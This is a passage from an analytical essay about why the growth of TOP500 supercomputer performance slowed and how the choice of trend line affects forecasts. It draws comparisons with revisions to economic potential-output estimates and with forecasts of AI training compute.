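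Forecasts from neighbouring starting dates are not separate tests, because they all run into the same slowdown. The TOP500 can show that a forecaster who stuck to the pre-2008 line after 2015 would have done very badly, but one list, with at most two or three independent ten-year forecasts, is not enough to determine which rule is best for computing in general. Baumgärtner and Farmer faced a similar problem with global solar and wind costs, and did not try to validate their global models on two short series because "any tests would be meaningless."

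The random walk has the advantage of giving a range, which the table doesn't show. With K at 0.34, θ at 0.63 and 22 years of data, Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a two-standard-deviation range of 2.8 petaflops to 6.2 exaflops for November 2026. The actual value, 2.857 petaflops, is just above the bottom of that range. However, that K comes from other technologies, and the entry level may be steadier than most because successive lists share so many machines. If K were half as large, the range would start at 19 petaflops, far above the actual value.

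## Why growth slowed, and whether it could resume

All four forecasts made in 2015 for the 500th machine were too high, because growth slowed again and nothing in the earlier data suggested it would. A forecaster who knew the cause of a slowdown would have a better basis for choosing a trend line than its fit to past data. If the cause was a parts shortage, the old line may be a fair guide again once the shortage ends, but a limit on how small transistors can get is permanent. The TOP500's editors have offered several explanations over the years that don't entirely agree.

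### Fewer processors per machine

In their 2015 paper, Strohmaier and colleagues split a supercomputer's speed into the number of processor sockets and the speed of the chip in each. A socket holds one processor chip, which may contain many cores, each running its own stream of instructions. They used only the machines new to each list and left out those with accelerators, such as graphics processors, or other special hardware.

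The number of sockets per machine grew by a factor of 1.29 a year until 2008 and 1.07 a year afterwards, while Linpack performance per socket grew by 1.45 a year throughout. Multiplying the two gives 1.87 before 2008 and 1.55 after, very close to the measured 1.91 and 1.55 for the 500th machine on the list. On a logarithmic scale, the drop in socket growth accounts for about nine-tenths of the slowdown. The match is good evidence for this explanation, although the socket counts are averages over many new machines and the measured growth rates are for the 500th machine alone.

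On this account, much of the growth before 2008 came from buyers adding processors, which they could hardly have kept doing. If the number of sockets per machine had continued to grow by a factor of 1.29 a year, the average machine would now have about 110 times as many as in 2008. At a factor of 1.07 a year, it would have 3.5 times as many. But the paper doesn't explain why buyers stopped adding sockets when they did.

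### The end of Dennard scaling

Four years later, Strohmaier blamed the end of Dennard scaling, according to The Next Platform. Dennard scaling is a rule that the IBM engineer Robert Dennard described in 1974. A switching transistor uses power proportional to C × V² × f, where C is its capacitance, V its voltage and f the clock speed. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of k, the capacitance falls by the same factor. They can also divide the voltage by k and multiply the clock speed by k, so the power per transistor falls by a factor of k². Each transistor's area also falls by a factor of k², so the chip runs faster without getting hotter.

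The rule fails once the voltage can't fall any further. The power per transistor then stays the same while the number of transistors per square millimetre rises by a factor of k², so a shrink that doubles the number of transistors also doubles the heat. The Next Platform dates the failure to between 2005 and 2007, when current leaking through very small transistors made chips overheat. *Yearly Update* (Kogge and Resnick, 2014), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, dates it to 2004. Clock speeds then stopped rising, and manufacturers instead increased the number of cores per socket by a factor of about 1.3 each year.

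This explanation conflicts with the socket figures. If weaker chips had caused the slowdown, growth in performance per socket should have slowed too, but it continued at a factor of 1.45 a year. On Linpack, extra cores made up for the stalled clock speeds. Kogge and Resnick found that the average Linpack performance of the ten fastest machines grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year across the whole period, including after clock speeds stopped rising.

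The two accounts fit together only if the end of Dennard scaling changed what buyers did. Doubling the clock speed reliably doubles the speed of a program, but doubling the number of cores helps less unless the program divides its work very well. Linpack divides its work better than most software, so a company could find that a new machine with an excellent Linpack score ran its own programs only a little faster. By Strohmaier's account, the commercial buyers who fill the lower part of the list then put off purchases or bought smaller machines, which would appear in the data as slower growth in sockets.

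Limits on electricity supply may have had the same effect. *TOP500 Meanderings* (Feldman, 2017) reported that the highest power draw on the list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 megawatts in 2017. An owner who has used up a building's power supply must build a larger one, wait for more efficient chips or rent computing elsewhere. Both explanations are plausible, but neither Strohmaier nor Feldman tested them against purchasing records.

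### Commercial and government buyers

Buyers' habits could also explain why growth in the 500th machine's performance slowed in 2008, while growth in the list's total slowed only in 2013. Government laboratories own most of the largest machines, and their annual budgets are fairly stable. Strohmaier suggested that when new hardware disappointed the laboratories, they saved for an extra year or two and bought a bigger machine. They could not keep waiting longer, partly because they also needed newer memory, networks and storage.

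By a rough calculation, the larger machines needed an extra 2.8-fold gain in performance to keep growing by a factor of 1.91 a year over the five years to 2013, when the 500th machine was growing by a factor of 1.55. A laboratory that bought every seven years instead of every five would have 1.4 times as much to spend on each machine, which covers about a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale. The Next Platform adds that many large machines adopted accelerators in those years. Végh (2019), in *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing*, estimated that accelerators made processors two to three times as fast in practice. Together the two gains are about large enough to close the gap, but a buyer can make each of them only once.

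Machines also stayed on the list longer. Strohmaier reported that their average age rose from 7.6 months to more than 15 between 2008 and 2013.

Strohmaier has become less sure of the cause. At a supercomputing conference in November 2025, he said that growth had "tremendously slowed down" and that "we don't have proof of what is actually the reason for that" (Lockwood, 2025, *SC'25 recap*). Feldman also wrote in 2017 that there was "no definitive cause." The socket figures remain the best direct evidence, but they end in 2014, before growth in the 500th machine's performance slowed for a second time.

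### Machines that are not on the list

Part of the later slowdown may come from owners not reporting their machines. VentureBeat counted 219 Chinese machines on the June 2019 list. The Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) gives 30 for June 2026, and Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) gives 18 for that November. If the two 2026 counts are right, Chinese machines made up nearly half of the 27 that dropped off the list between June and November.

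China has kept building supercomputers. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) reported that it was known to have several exascale-class systems (about an exaflop each) but no longer took part in the TOP500 list. The Ukrainian trade magazine Компьютерное Обозрение's *TOP500* (2026) dates the near-complete stop in submissions to 2023 and attributes it partly to security and reluctance to reveal designs during the dispute with the United States over chip exports. It also cites media reports that the builders of LineShine, the number one machine, could submit it without extra approval because they had no state funding. Those reports suggest that LineShine is on the list because of how it was funded, while other Chinese machines, possibly faster, are not.

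Lockwood points out that the companies that build the largest AI data centres mostly never started submitting. Microsoft is an exception, with its Eagle system seventh on the November 2026 list. According to The Next Platform, some American academic sites also don't submit, including the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois.

Machines missing from the list could explain the whole shortfall from either trend line only if there were hundreds of them. In November 2026 the 100th machine ran at 22.74 petaflops, according to Tom's Hardware. The 1.55 line puts the 500th machine at 29 petaflops, so more than 400 unlisted machines above that speed would have to exist for the line to hold. The pre-2008 line puts it at 1.35 exaflops, and only three listed machines are that fast, so 497 unlisted ones would be needed.

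A more modest assumption is that there are 200 unlisted Chinese machines, all fast enough to rank above today's 300th. If speeds fall off smoothly between the 100th place and the 500th, adding them would raise the entry level from 2.857 to about 5.5 petaflops. The entry level would have grown by a factor of 1.27 a year since June 2018 instead of 1.18. Missing Chinese machines could therefore account for a real part of the recent slowdown, but growth would still be far below 1.55 a year.

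ITPro cites an Epoch AI estimate that the biggest known AI data centres had the computing power of 15.8 million Nvidia H100 chips in November 2026. By coincidence, that is almost exactly what it would take to put the entry level back on its pre-2008 line, which would require 497 machines of 1.35 exaflops each. JUPITER, the German machine in fifth place, reached an exaflop with 5,884 nodes, each holding four Nvidia chips of the same generation as the H100. At that rate, the 497 machines would need about 15.8 million chips.

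This comparison makes the earlier line look better than it should, because an H100-equivalent measures the kind of arithmetic that AI uses, and many newer chips do relatively little in 64 bits. Lux, a machine at Oak Ridge that entered the November 2026 list in 14th place, can reach 317 petaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, 20 exaflops in 8-bit and 40 exaflops in 4-bit, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). Its 8-bit speed is 63 times its 64-bit speed. Lockwood notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer about the same 64-bit speed as the previous generation, Hopper, with faster memory. A company that moved from Hopper to Blackwell would therefore gain little speed per chip on Linpack, which uses 64-bit arithmetic.

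The TOP500's rules add to this gap. The Ozaki scheme breaks each 64-bit number into shorter pieces, multiplies them on the fast low-precision circuits and adds up the results. Lockwood reports that it can match the accuracy of 64-bit hardware in much less time, but the TOP500 does not allow it. If the editors changed that rule, scores would rise without any change in the machines, and a trend line through the new scores would falsely show a recovery.

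### The shortage of 2026

The November 2026 list had 27 new machines, a record low "by a wide margin," according to TOP500 (2026). ITPro reports that the organisers attribute the low number to competition with AI companies for memory and other parts.

Other evidence supports them. A year earlier, Strohmaier had noticed that Blackwell chips were only starting to appear on the list, though Nvidia had been shipping them in volume for most of a year. He suggested that supercomputer buyers were uneasy about the chips. Lockwood disagreed, saying that AI companies were getting them first. The largest newcomer in November 2026, South Korea's HANGANG, fits Lockwood's explanation. It reached 342.6 petaflops on Hopper chips, a generation that was already three years old in 2025.

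But the number of new machines began to fall long before the shortage. Until 2012 an average list had about 190. The organisers announced a record low in 2020 (Végh, 2020, *Finally, how many efficiencies the supercomputers have?*). The November 2025 list had 45, with a combined peak of 1.48 exaflops by The Next Platform's count, about half of what the June 2025 list had added and roughly a third of the November 2024 figure. A shortage in 2026 may explain the drop from 45 to 27, but it can't explain the earlier drop from 190 to 45.

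The entry level also rose at about its usual pace. It has grown by a factor of 1.14 a year since November 2020, which would give a rise of 5.6 percent in five months, and it actually rose 7.3 percent. But the total fell behind its pace since 2018, which would have taken it from 18.74 exaflops in June to about 21.5 in November. It reached 19.57, or 9 percent less.

A gap of that size is not unusual for a series that grows unevenly. The Next Platform's *Top500 Supers* (2024) describes a buying cycle of about three years and reports that the total rose 56.7 percent in the year to June 2024, well above the average rate. One year of large deliveries to national laboratories could close the 9 percent gap.

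AI capacity has meanwhile grown much faster than the list. Epoch AI's growth factor of 2.5 a year for new capacity reflects company spending as well as chip improvements. In effect, AI companies have resumed supercomputer buyers' pre-2008 practice of adding more processors every year.

### Forecasts built from causes

Some researchers have tried to forecast supercomputer performance from the machines' parts rather than from a trend. Kogge and Resnick updated a model from a 2008 study for DARPA, the US defence research agency. For machines with conventional processors, they fixed the chip's area at 220 square millimetres and each core at 341 million transistors, so the number of cores per chip grew only as transistors shrank. They then set yearly limits on arithmetic per core, processors per board, boards per rack, racks per machine and power per rack.

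The model did well at first. Kogge and Resnick checked it against TOP500 data up to 2012. Conventional machines fell between its optimistic projection, which assumes that moving data takes less and less energy, and its pessimistic projection, which assumes that it does not. After 2010 they stayed close to the optimistic projection. Machines built from many low-power chips fell below both, mainly because their owners bought fewer racks than the model allowed.

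The model's assumptions also include a slowdown. Its largest machine grows from 24,000 sockets in 2008 to 307,200 in 2015 and then stops growing, and arithmetic per core stops rising in 2013. After 2015 only the number of cores per chip increases, from 60 to 770 by 2026, or by a factor of 1.26 a year. At a clock speed of 2.5 gigahertz, the middle of the range that Kogge and Resnick give for such chips, these assumptions produce a peak exaflop in 2020, which is close to Frontier's arrival in June 2022.

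The model's total was nearly right because errors in its parts partly cancelled. LineShine has 45,360 chips (13,789,440 cores at 304 per chip), about a seventh of the number of sockets in the model's largest machine. Each chip has a peak speed nearly four times that of the model's chip for 2026. Kogge and Resnick had doubted that anyone could build 600 racks at the highest power they allowed.

Végh's 2019 forecast started from Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job that can't be divided limits the gain from adding processors. If s is that fraction of the work and k the number of processors, then

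speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

As k grows, the speedup approaches 1/s, so no machine can run faster than one processor's speed divided by s. Végh counted in s everything that leaves processors waiting, including the operating system and the time signals take to cross the machine. He estimated s from the gap between each machine's Linpack score and its theoretical peak. For Summit, then one of the leading machines, the estimate was about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. He predicted that, without a breakthrough in technology, extending existing designs to more processors would make Linpack performance level off at around 0.35 exaflops.

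Japan's Fugaku passed that level in 2020. In a follow-up paper updated late in 2021, Végh still concluded that supercomputers had "reached their technical limitations" and saw no sign of Frontier or Aurora, another planned American exaflop machine. Frontier reached an exaflop about half a year later. The ten fastest machines are now all above 0.35 exaflops, and the tenth, Switzerland's Alps, is at 0.4349 exaflops, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

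Amdahl's law is correct, so the error must be in the numbers Végh put into it. LineShine has a peak of 2.736 exaflops, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), and a Linpack score of 2.198. With these figures, Végh's formula gives an s of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁸, a tenth of Summit's. At a peak of about 198 billion flop/s per core, the ceiling for a machine of this design is around 11 exaflops. Végh had extrapolated from 2019 designs, and engineers have since improved both s and the speed of each core.

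Végh's looser forecasts did better, though one was wrong. On very optimistic assumptions, he put the limit for Linpack below 10 exaflops, and no machine has approached that. He put the limit for the memory-bound HPCG benchmark "surely below 0.01 EFlops," but LineShine has reached 0.022.

Energy is a more serious candidate for a lasting limit. Semiconductor Engineering (2023) found that between 2008 and 2023 the speed of the fastest machine grew by a factor of 1.56 a year, while its energy efficiency grew by a factor of only 1.38. Power use therefore had to grow by about 13 percent a year. Frontier delivered about 53 gigaflops per watt in 2023. If efficiency had kept growing at the same rate, the leading machine would now deliver about 160 gigaflops per watt, but LineShine delivers 52, and JUPITER, the most efficient of the five exaflop machines, delivers 63. These figures may exaggerate the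 problem, because JUPITER uses old chips and LineShine uses no accelerators.

Power is also less of a barrier for AI companies. LineShine draws 42 megawatts, while Lockwood describes a site beside Argonne National Laboratory that could supply an AI data centre with up to a gigawatt. A national laboratory's power limit comes partly from its budget, so it doesn't limit how large a machine others can build.

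### Which line each explanation supports

Each explanation implies a different line, and a different pattern in future lists:

| Explanation | Line it would justify | What later lists should show |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary shortage | The line from before the shortage, extended unchanged | A catch-up once parts are available |
| One-time gain used up | A line refitted to the years after the gain ended | Steady, slower growth with no catch-up |
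| Physical limit | A projection from the latest value, with growth that keeps falling | Each refitted line proves too high |
| Change in who reports | No line through the list; a series with wider coverage | The list and the wider market keep diverging |

The shortage is a good reason not to refit the trend line to the November 2026 list alone. But it doesn't support the pre-2008 line, because a 9 percent gap in the total is tiny compared with a 470-fold gap at the entry level.

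The socket figures support refitting the trend line after 2008 and suggest a growth factor of 1.55 a year. Performance per socket grew by a factor of 1.45 a year and the number of sockets by 1.07, which together give 1.55, and the 500th machine kept to that pace until 2018. The later drop to 1.18 needs another explanation, because chips did not slow that much on average. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips grew 41 percent a year. More likely causes are that owners keep machines in service longer and that some machines are missing from the list. Both depend on owners' decisions, which could change faster than the physical limits on chips.

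Of the explanations for the slowdown, a physical limit has the weakest support so far, because machines have passed the only precise ceiling anyone has proposed. Physical limits may matter more later. Strohmaier expects another significant slowdown when Moore's law ends, and he thinks its effects will be immediate because buyers have already used up the ways of postponing them. A forecaster who accepts this should allow for a lower growth rate in the 2030s, whichever trend line fits the data today.

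Growth on the list could resume if AI demand eased and supercomputer buyers got newer chips, although chips designed for low-precision arithmetic would raise their Linpack scores less than new chips did in the past. Growth would also appear to resume if AI companies began submitting their machines. A few hundred of these would raise the entry level many times over in a single list, and a trend line through that jump would reflect a change in coverage. It would make sense to start a new series at that date.

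## Does a lower line make a slowdown look normal?

Some causes of the slowdown lie in decisions that people could change, such as how long owners keep a machine. If buyers, chip makers and governments come to treat the slower rate as normal, they may stop trying to beat it. This worry about refitting has four steps:

1. A refitted line removes the shortfall from view.
2. People plan, and judge results, by the line they see.
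3. Lower expectations lead them to invest less money or effort.
4. Growth then stays slow for reasons other than physics.

This worry comes from two ideas outside computing. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described "shifting baselines", in which each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of its career as the natural level and so underestimated the long decline. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster to describe how NASA's engineers came to accept damage to the shuttle's rocket seals because earlier flights had survived it. Both ideas explain how people can start to see worse conditions as normal, but neither shows that a lower trend line slows an industry down.

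The first step is arithmetic, because a least-squares line always passes through the middle of the points it is fitted to. This step matters only if the analyst also removes the earlier line from the chart. The other three steps are claims about behaviour and need evidence.

### Supercomputer spending after 2017

Writers on supercomputing have used the phrase "new normal" at least twice. In July 2017 Feldman wrote on the TOP500 website that, without a more fundamental technology, slower growth would be "the new normal… until something else comes along." The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm*, on the November 2019 list, told readers they would have to accept "the new normal of the post-Dennard era."

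Both gave a physical reason for expecting the slowdown to last, so neither is a clear case of normalising it. Feldman also called the decline the most worrisome trend on recent lists and compared it with the historical rate. But he admitted that the cause was uncertain, which makes his physical reason weaker than he implied.

In the same article, he reported that market analysts had lowered their forecasts. Hyperion Research expected sales of supercomputing servers to grow 5.8 percent a year, down from 7.3 percent in its 2012 forecast. Intersect360 Research expected 4.7 percent, down from 7.0 percent in 2010, but its older figure covered the whole market and the newer one covered only servers, so the size of that cut is unclear.

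These are forecasts of revenue, and the difference in growth is too small to explain much of the slowdown in speed. After five years, growth of 5.8 percent a year instead of 7.3 percent leaves sales about 7 percent lower. Over the same period, the slower growth of the TOP500's combined performance since June 2018 leaves the total about 50 percent lower than the earlier growth rate would have.

The lower forecasts did not hold spending down either. *HPC Market Hits Record Revenues in 2016* (Feldman, 2017) reported that Hyperion expected the whole market, including storage, software and services, to grow from $22.4 billion in 2016 to $30.3 billion in 2021. Late in 2021, HPCwire's *Hyperion Research Says 2021 Will Be an Exceptional Growth Year* reported that the firm expected that year's total to exceed $31 billion, excluding cloud computing.

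Sales then accelerated. *Market Update* (Joseph, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) puts server sales for 2025 at just under $30 billion, up 15 percent in a year. Growth of 5.8 percent a year from the $11.2 billion of 2016 would have given only about $19 billion. Part of the difference comes from a change in counting, because Hyperion Research's *HPC and AI Market Update* (2024) raised the estimated size of the server market by 36.7 percent and began to include less traditional suppliers. Without that increase, 2025 sales would be roughly $22 billion, still above the lowered forecast and slightly above what growth of 7.3 percent a year would have given.

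Intersect360 was more pessimistic about 2025. Snell (2025), in *Five Big Questions for HPC AI*, expected the market to shrink by 4.5 percent that year. The two firms count different things, so it is hard to say which is closer. But Snell attributed the expected decline to cuts to American academic grants and to some national agencies, which are political decisions unrelated to a trend line.

Overall spending on supercomputers rose while performance growth slowed further, which gives little support to the claim that lower expectations cut investment. Joseph and colleagues report that buyers now purchase fewer nodes (the individual computers that make up a large machine) because each one costs more. The claim is more plausible for smaller buyers. The same analysts say that the lower end of the market continues to struggle, and growth has slowed most at the lower end of the TOP500.

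### Moore's law as a target

The best evidence that an industry plans by a trend line is that chip makers wrote their road maps around Moore's law. Zhang describes the law as an observation whose main significance is economic. If a target can speed an industry up, lowering it might slow the industry down.

Moore's 1975 revision is an obvious test because it changed the doubling time from one year to two. This halved the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, a far larger cut than any market analyst has made. By Zhang's account, the law remained accurate for at least 20 years afterwards, so the lower target did not set off a downward spiral. Nobody can know whether engineers would have done better with the old target. Moore also had a technical reason for the change, so it was not normalising in the sense used here.

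Keeping the same target did not keep performance growing at its old rate when the technology changed. Zhang explains that, before 2005, each new generation of chips roughly doubled in performance because clock speeds rose by about 40 percent and designers could use twice the transistor density to get about 41 percent more performance. Performance stopped doubling when clock speeds stalled, although chip makers kept adding transistors.

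Intel's experience suggests that a lower target often follows a slowdown. In July 2015, after Intel's latest chips had arrived late, its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that the company was taking closer to two and a half years than two to move from one manufacturing process to the next. Its main rival, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, did not slow down to match, and had a comparable next-generation process in mass production in 2018, about a year before Intel shipped its own in volume. Such competition discourages one company from lowering its standards, but it protects less when the whole industry slows together.

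The name "Moore's law" does hide changes in the expected rate of improvement, much as Pauly described. In 1965 the law meant a thousandfold gain over ten years, and after 1975 it meant a 32-fold gain. Zhang estimates that transistor density now takes more than three years to double, which gives at most a tenfold gain over ten years. He bets that his own slower curve will last another 20 years. A claim that chips are "on Moore's law" therefore means little without a stated doubling time.

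### Potential output after 2008

Economists have much better evidence on what happens when forecasters lower a reference line. One such line is potential output, an estimate of how much an economy can produce without generating inflationary pressure. The output gap is the distance between potential and actual output, and a large gap is an argument for lower interest rates or more public spending.

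After the 2008 financial crisis, American output fell below its trend line and did not return, and forecasters lowered the line. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for the US Congress, cut its projection of potential output in 2017 by about 7 percent between January 2007 and February 2014, according to the summary quoted in beSpacific's *Revisions to CBO's Projection of Potential Output Since 2007*. The economist Valerie Ramey (2018) calculates that by 2017 the CBO had lowered its figure for the end of 2016 by about 11 percent.

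Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate (2018), in *The Cyclical Sensitivity in Estimates of Potential Output*, tested whether such revisions contain information about the future. They examined events that should leave an economy's capacity unchanged, such as unexpected changes in interest rates or government spending. These events moved output only temporarily, but estimates of potential output gradually moved in the same direction. Changes in productivity do alter capacity, but the estimates took several years to reflect them.

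This was true of estimates from several official bodies, including the Congressional Budget Office, the Federal Reserve and the International Monetary Fund. Coibion and colleagues could reproduce the pattern almost exactly with a simple statistical filter, in effect a weighted average of recent growth. A refitted trend line works in much the same way.

A lowered estimate is therefore weak evidence that the lost output is gone for good. It can also make an explanation circular. The CBO attributed about two-thirds of the unusually slow recovery to slower growth in potential output, but if potential output is partly an average of recent growth, that explanation partly restates the slow growth. However, Brookings' *The Bad News in the CBO Report* attributes about half of the revision to potential output since 2007 to trends that began before the recession.

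With the line lowered, the gap between potential and actual output seemed to have closed, so the Federal Reserve saw little slack left in the economy. Coibion and colleagues call this a primary motivation for its interest-rate rises. This is direct evidence that people base their plans on the trend line they see.

*The Permanent Effects of Fiscal Consolidations* (Fatás and Summers, 2017) describes how a lower estimate of potential output could reinforce itself. Governments rely partly on these estimates to judge whether they can afford their debts. If a lower estimate leads them to cut spending or raise taxes, output falls, forecasters lower the estimate again, and the case for further cuts looks stronger.

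The test used IMF forecasts for 22 European countries that planned budget cuts of different sizes for 2010 and 2011. For every 1 percent that the cuts took off output in those years, actual output in 2015 was still about 1.2 percent below the IMF's forecast, and the estimate of potential output was about 1 percent lower.

The study tests whether budget cuts lowered output and then the estimates, but not whether lower estimates caused the cuts, so that part of the loop remains an assumption. Fatás and Summers also warn that interest rates were already near zero in many countries, which makes cuts more damaging than usual, and that countries that cut early may have kept cutting.

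In a footnote on his blog, Mainly Macro (2017), the economist Simon Wren-Lewis raises a possibility closer to the worry about computing. He suggests that Britain might have settled into a slow-growth equilibrium in which most firms are so pessimistic that they hardly innovate. He gives no evidence for this and thinks it more likely that austerity and then Brexit made firms too uncertain to invest.

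There is good economic evidence on how estimates fall after a slump and how policymakers use them, but much weaker evidence on whether the lower estimates prolong the slump. The comparison with computing is also weakest on this last question, because a central bank can raise output by cutting interest rates, and no institution has comparable control over chips.

### What an outdated line costs

Coibion and colleagues made their own estimate of potential output, which put American output about 5 percent below potential in early 2017. Ramey agrees with their criticism of the official estimates but shows that theirs has the opposite fault. It assumes long-run growth of 3.1 percent a year, the average for 1977 to 2007, but actual growth in the 30 years to 2018 was slower, so the gap between their line and actual output widens by about 0.6 percent a year. By 2018 the gap was 6.6 percent, three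 times its size at the end of the recession, although unemployment had fallen to 3.9 percent.

Ramey calculates that a 6.6 percent gap would put the sustainable unemployment rate at about 0.6 percent, 3.3 points below the actual rate. She uses a common rule of thumb that output is about 2 percent below potential for each percentage point of unemployment above its sustainable rate. The United States has never had unemployment as low as 0.6 percent, even in the Second World War. She also finds that their estimate for the end of 2016 came down almost as far as the CBO's, so most of the CBO's revision was probably right.

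If a trend line keeps growing faster than the data after a slowdown, the gap widens without limit, and ordinary progress looks like failure. The fastest machine on the TOP500 has doubled in speed about every two years since June 2018, which matches the current version of Moore's law. Yet it falls almost half a year further behind the pre-2008 trend line each year.

An old line can also encourage people to wait for a rebound. According to Mainly Macro, productivity made up the lost ground after every British recession in the 50 years before 2008, then grew at about 2.25 percent a year. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's official forecaster, was more cautious. It assumed no catch-up and in effect projected from the latest value at the old average growth rate, but its forecasts were still too optimistic year after year. *Alternative scenarios for trend productivity* (2025)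 reports that the OBR had lowered its medium-term growth assumption from about 2.2 percent to 1¼ percent over ten years. The OBR cut its forecast of productivity growth again in November 2025, in *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025).

In the United States, the Heritage Foundation's *Questions Raised by the CBO Report* made a similar complaint. The foundation is a conservative think tank with its own reasons to criticise the CBO, but its point is fair. In each annual outlook from 2009 to 2013, the CBO forecast a strong recovery about two years away, and growth from 2010 to 2012 averaged only 2.1 percent a year.

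Such errors are expensive. Thwaites and Christensen (2025) estimated in *Trend setters* that lowering Britain's assumed productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points would leave a £14 billion shortfall in the public finances by 2029–30, equivalent to about 2p on the basic rate of income tax. A government that plans on an outdated growth rate discovers the shortfall later and has less time to close it. Coibion and colleagues think the Federal Reserve overstimulated the American economy in the 1970s because it misjudged potential output, and they cite research attributing much of that decade's inflation to this.

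Supercomputer buyers face the same risk on a smaller scale. A university that trusted the pre-2008 line in mid-2015 would have expected to need about an exaflop to enter the list in November 2026, when 2.857 petaflops was enough. The Next Platform suggested in 2019 that the race to build exaflop machines attracted billions of dollars for research but may have led smaller buyers to delay spending until they saw which designs worked. If so, an ambitious target can slow the list's growth for a few years.

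### Showing both lines

An analyst can avoid both errors by drawing both lines, giving the shortfall from each in years and explaining the choice of years for each. Hennessy and Patterson's textbook does part of this for processors. The table applies the method to the 500th-ranked machine on the TOP500 list. The first two trend lines start from its actual speed in June 2008, and the third is a fit to the four speeds measured between June 2018 and November 2026.

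| Date | Actual speed | Earlier line (1.91 a year) | 2015 refit (1.55 a year) | Latest refit (1.17 a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2015 | 165 teraflops | 2.5 years behind | 0.4 years behind | – |
| June 2018 | 716 teraflops | 3.2 years behind | on the line | 0.6 years behind |
| Nov. 2020 | 1.32 petaflops | 4.7 years behind | 1.0 year behind | 0.9 years ahead |
| Nov. 2026 | 2.857 petaflops | 9.5 years behind | 5.3 years behind | 0.1 years behind |

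The change in the shortfall is more informative than its size. The number of years behind would stay the same if growth had returned to the old pace, and would fall if the machines were catching up. Instead, the gap from the earlier line grew by 4.8 years between November 2020 and November 2026, so the 500th machine advanced by only about 1.2 years' worth of the old growth in six years. The 2015 refit helps to date the second slowdown, but a reader who saw only the latest refit would notice neither slowdown.

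A reader could take either line for a neutral standard unless the report explains the limits of each. The earlier line is a doubtful target because it depends on buyers adding ever more processors. The latest refit also reflects owners' decisions about replacing and reporting machines, so it is a doubtful measure of what the technology allows.

Forecasters can publish alternatives alongside a central forecast, as Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) did for productivity in March 2025. It published two. In one, the recent weakness proved temporary and growth averaged 1.2 percent a year; in the other, the weakness continued, with growth at 0.3 percent. By 2029 the two paths were 1.3 percent above and 3.2 percent below the central one, and the OBR worked out the effect of each on the public finances. IFS's *OBR successive forecasts for productivity growth and out-turn* (2025) compares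 the OBR's past forecasts with what happened and shows that they were usually too high.

A reader of Mainly Macro suggested drawing such charts so that growth on trend appears as a flat line. For computing, an analyst would divide each measurement by the earlier trend line's value for that date. The plotted values would then fall during a slowdown, whereas on an ordinary logarithmic chart they would only rise more slowly.

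Drawing two lines has drawbacks. A buyer still has to plan on one number, and an advocate can quote whichever line suits the case. The earlier line also becomes less relevant with age, so analysts need a rule for when to drop it. Thwaites and Christensen recommend that the OBR review its growth assumption every year and publish its conclusions. They supported a lower assumption in 2025 even though they estimated the latest year's productivity growth at a healthy 1.6 percent, because growth in a single year is too erratic to outweigh a long run of weak years. An annual review of the TOP500 lines would similarly discourage analysts from refitting after one poor list, such as November 2026, and from keeping a line for decades without checking whether it is still achievable.

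## What the choice does to forecasts of AI compute

A university that uses the wrong trend line buys a machine of the wrong size. AI forecasters extend their trend lines much further, often for decades, to estimate when someone will be able to afford a training run a thousand times larger than today's. Performance growth in the TOP500 reflects both better chips and bigger budgets, so these forecasters need a trend line for price-performance alone. The published ones imply anything from a 6-fold to a 300-fold gain over ten years.

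### Spending, price-performance and time

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single operation, as opposed to the operations per second that flop/s measures. Training compute is a product:

training compute = S × p × T × u

Here S is the cost of the hardware in dollars, p is its price-performance in flop/s per dollar, T is the length of the training run in seconds, and u is the share of peak speed that the run achieves.

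Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, gives figures for all four. He estimates that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the size behind the largest models of 2024, cost $4 billion to $5 billion with everything around the chips included. In 16-bit arithmetic it reaches 10²⁰ flop/s, or about 22 billion flop/s per dollar. He assumes a run of three and a half months at 40 percent of peak speed, which gives

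$4.5 billion × 22 billion × 9.2 million seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is close to the 3 × 10²⁶ he estimates for those models.

A cluster's speed is its cost multiplied by its price-performance, so the annual growth factors of the two multiply as well. Nesov calculates that the speed of the leading training cluster would rise about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Between 2024 and 2026, the cost of each cluster grew about 2.35-fold a year and price-performance about 1.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more than two-thirds of the growth in those two years came from higher spending.

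A hardware trend line affects the product only through p. Other forecasting models use the same split. One by Epoch AI combines investment and price-performance into "physical FLOP" and has a separate term for better algorithms. Longer training runs can add a little compute, but extending a run from three months to six doubles its compute only once, and a company is unlikely to wait three years for a model.

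### Six published lines

The steepest trend line in common use comes from AI Impacts, which reported in 2017 that for 25 years computing power per dollar had risen tenfold about every four years. That is a doubling every 1.2 years, nearly as fast as the yearly doubling Kurzweil described in 2001.

AI Impacts then checked whether recent hardware was keeping up. Using peak 32-bit speeds and launch prices of graphics processors (GPUs) from Wikipedia, it found that performance per dollar rose tenfold every 10 to 16 years. It also collected archived pages from Passmark, a benchmarking site, that listed the 50 most cost-effective GPUs at various dates. It tracked the 95th-percentile chip on each page to avoid outliers and found a tenfold gain every 12 years.

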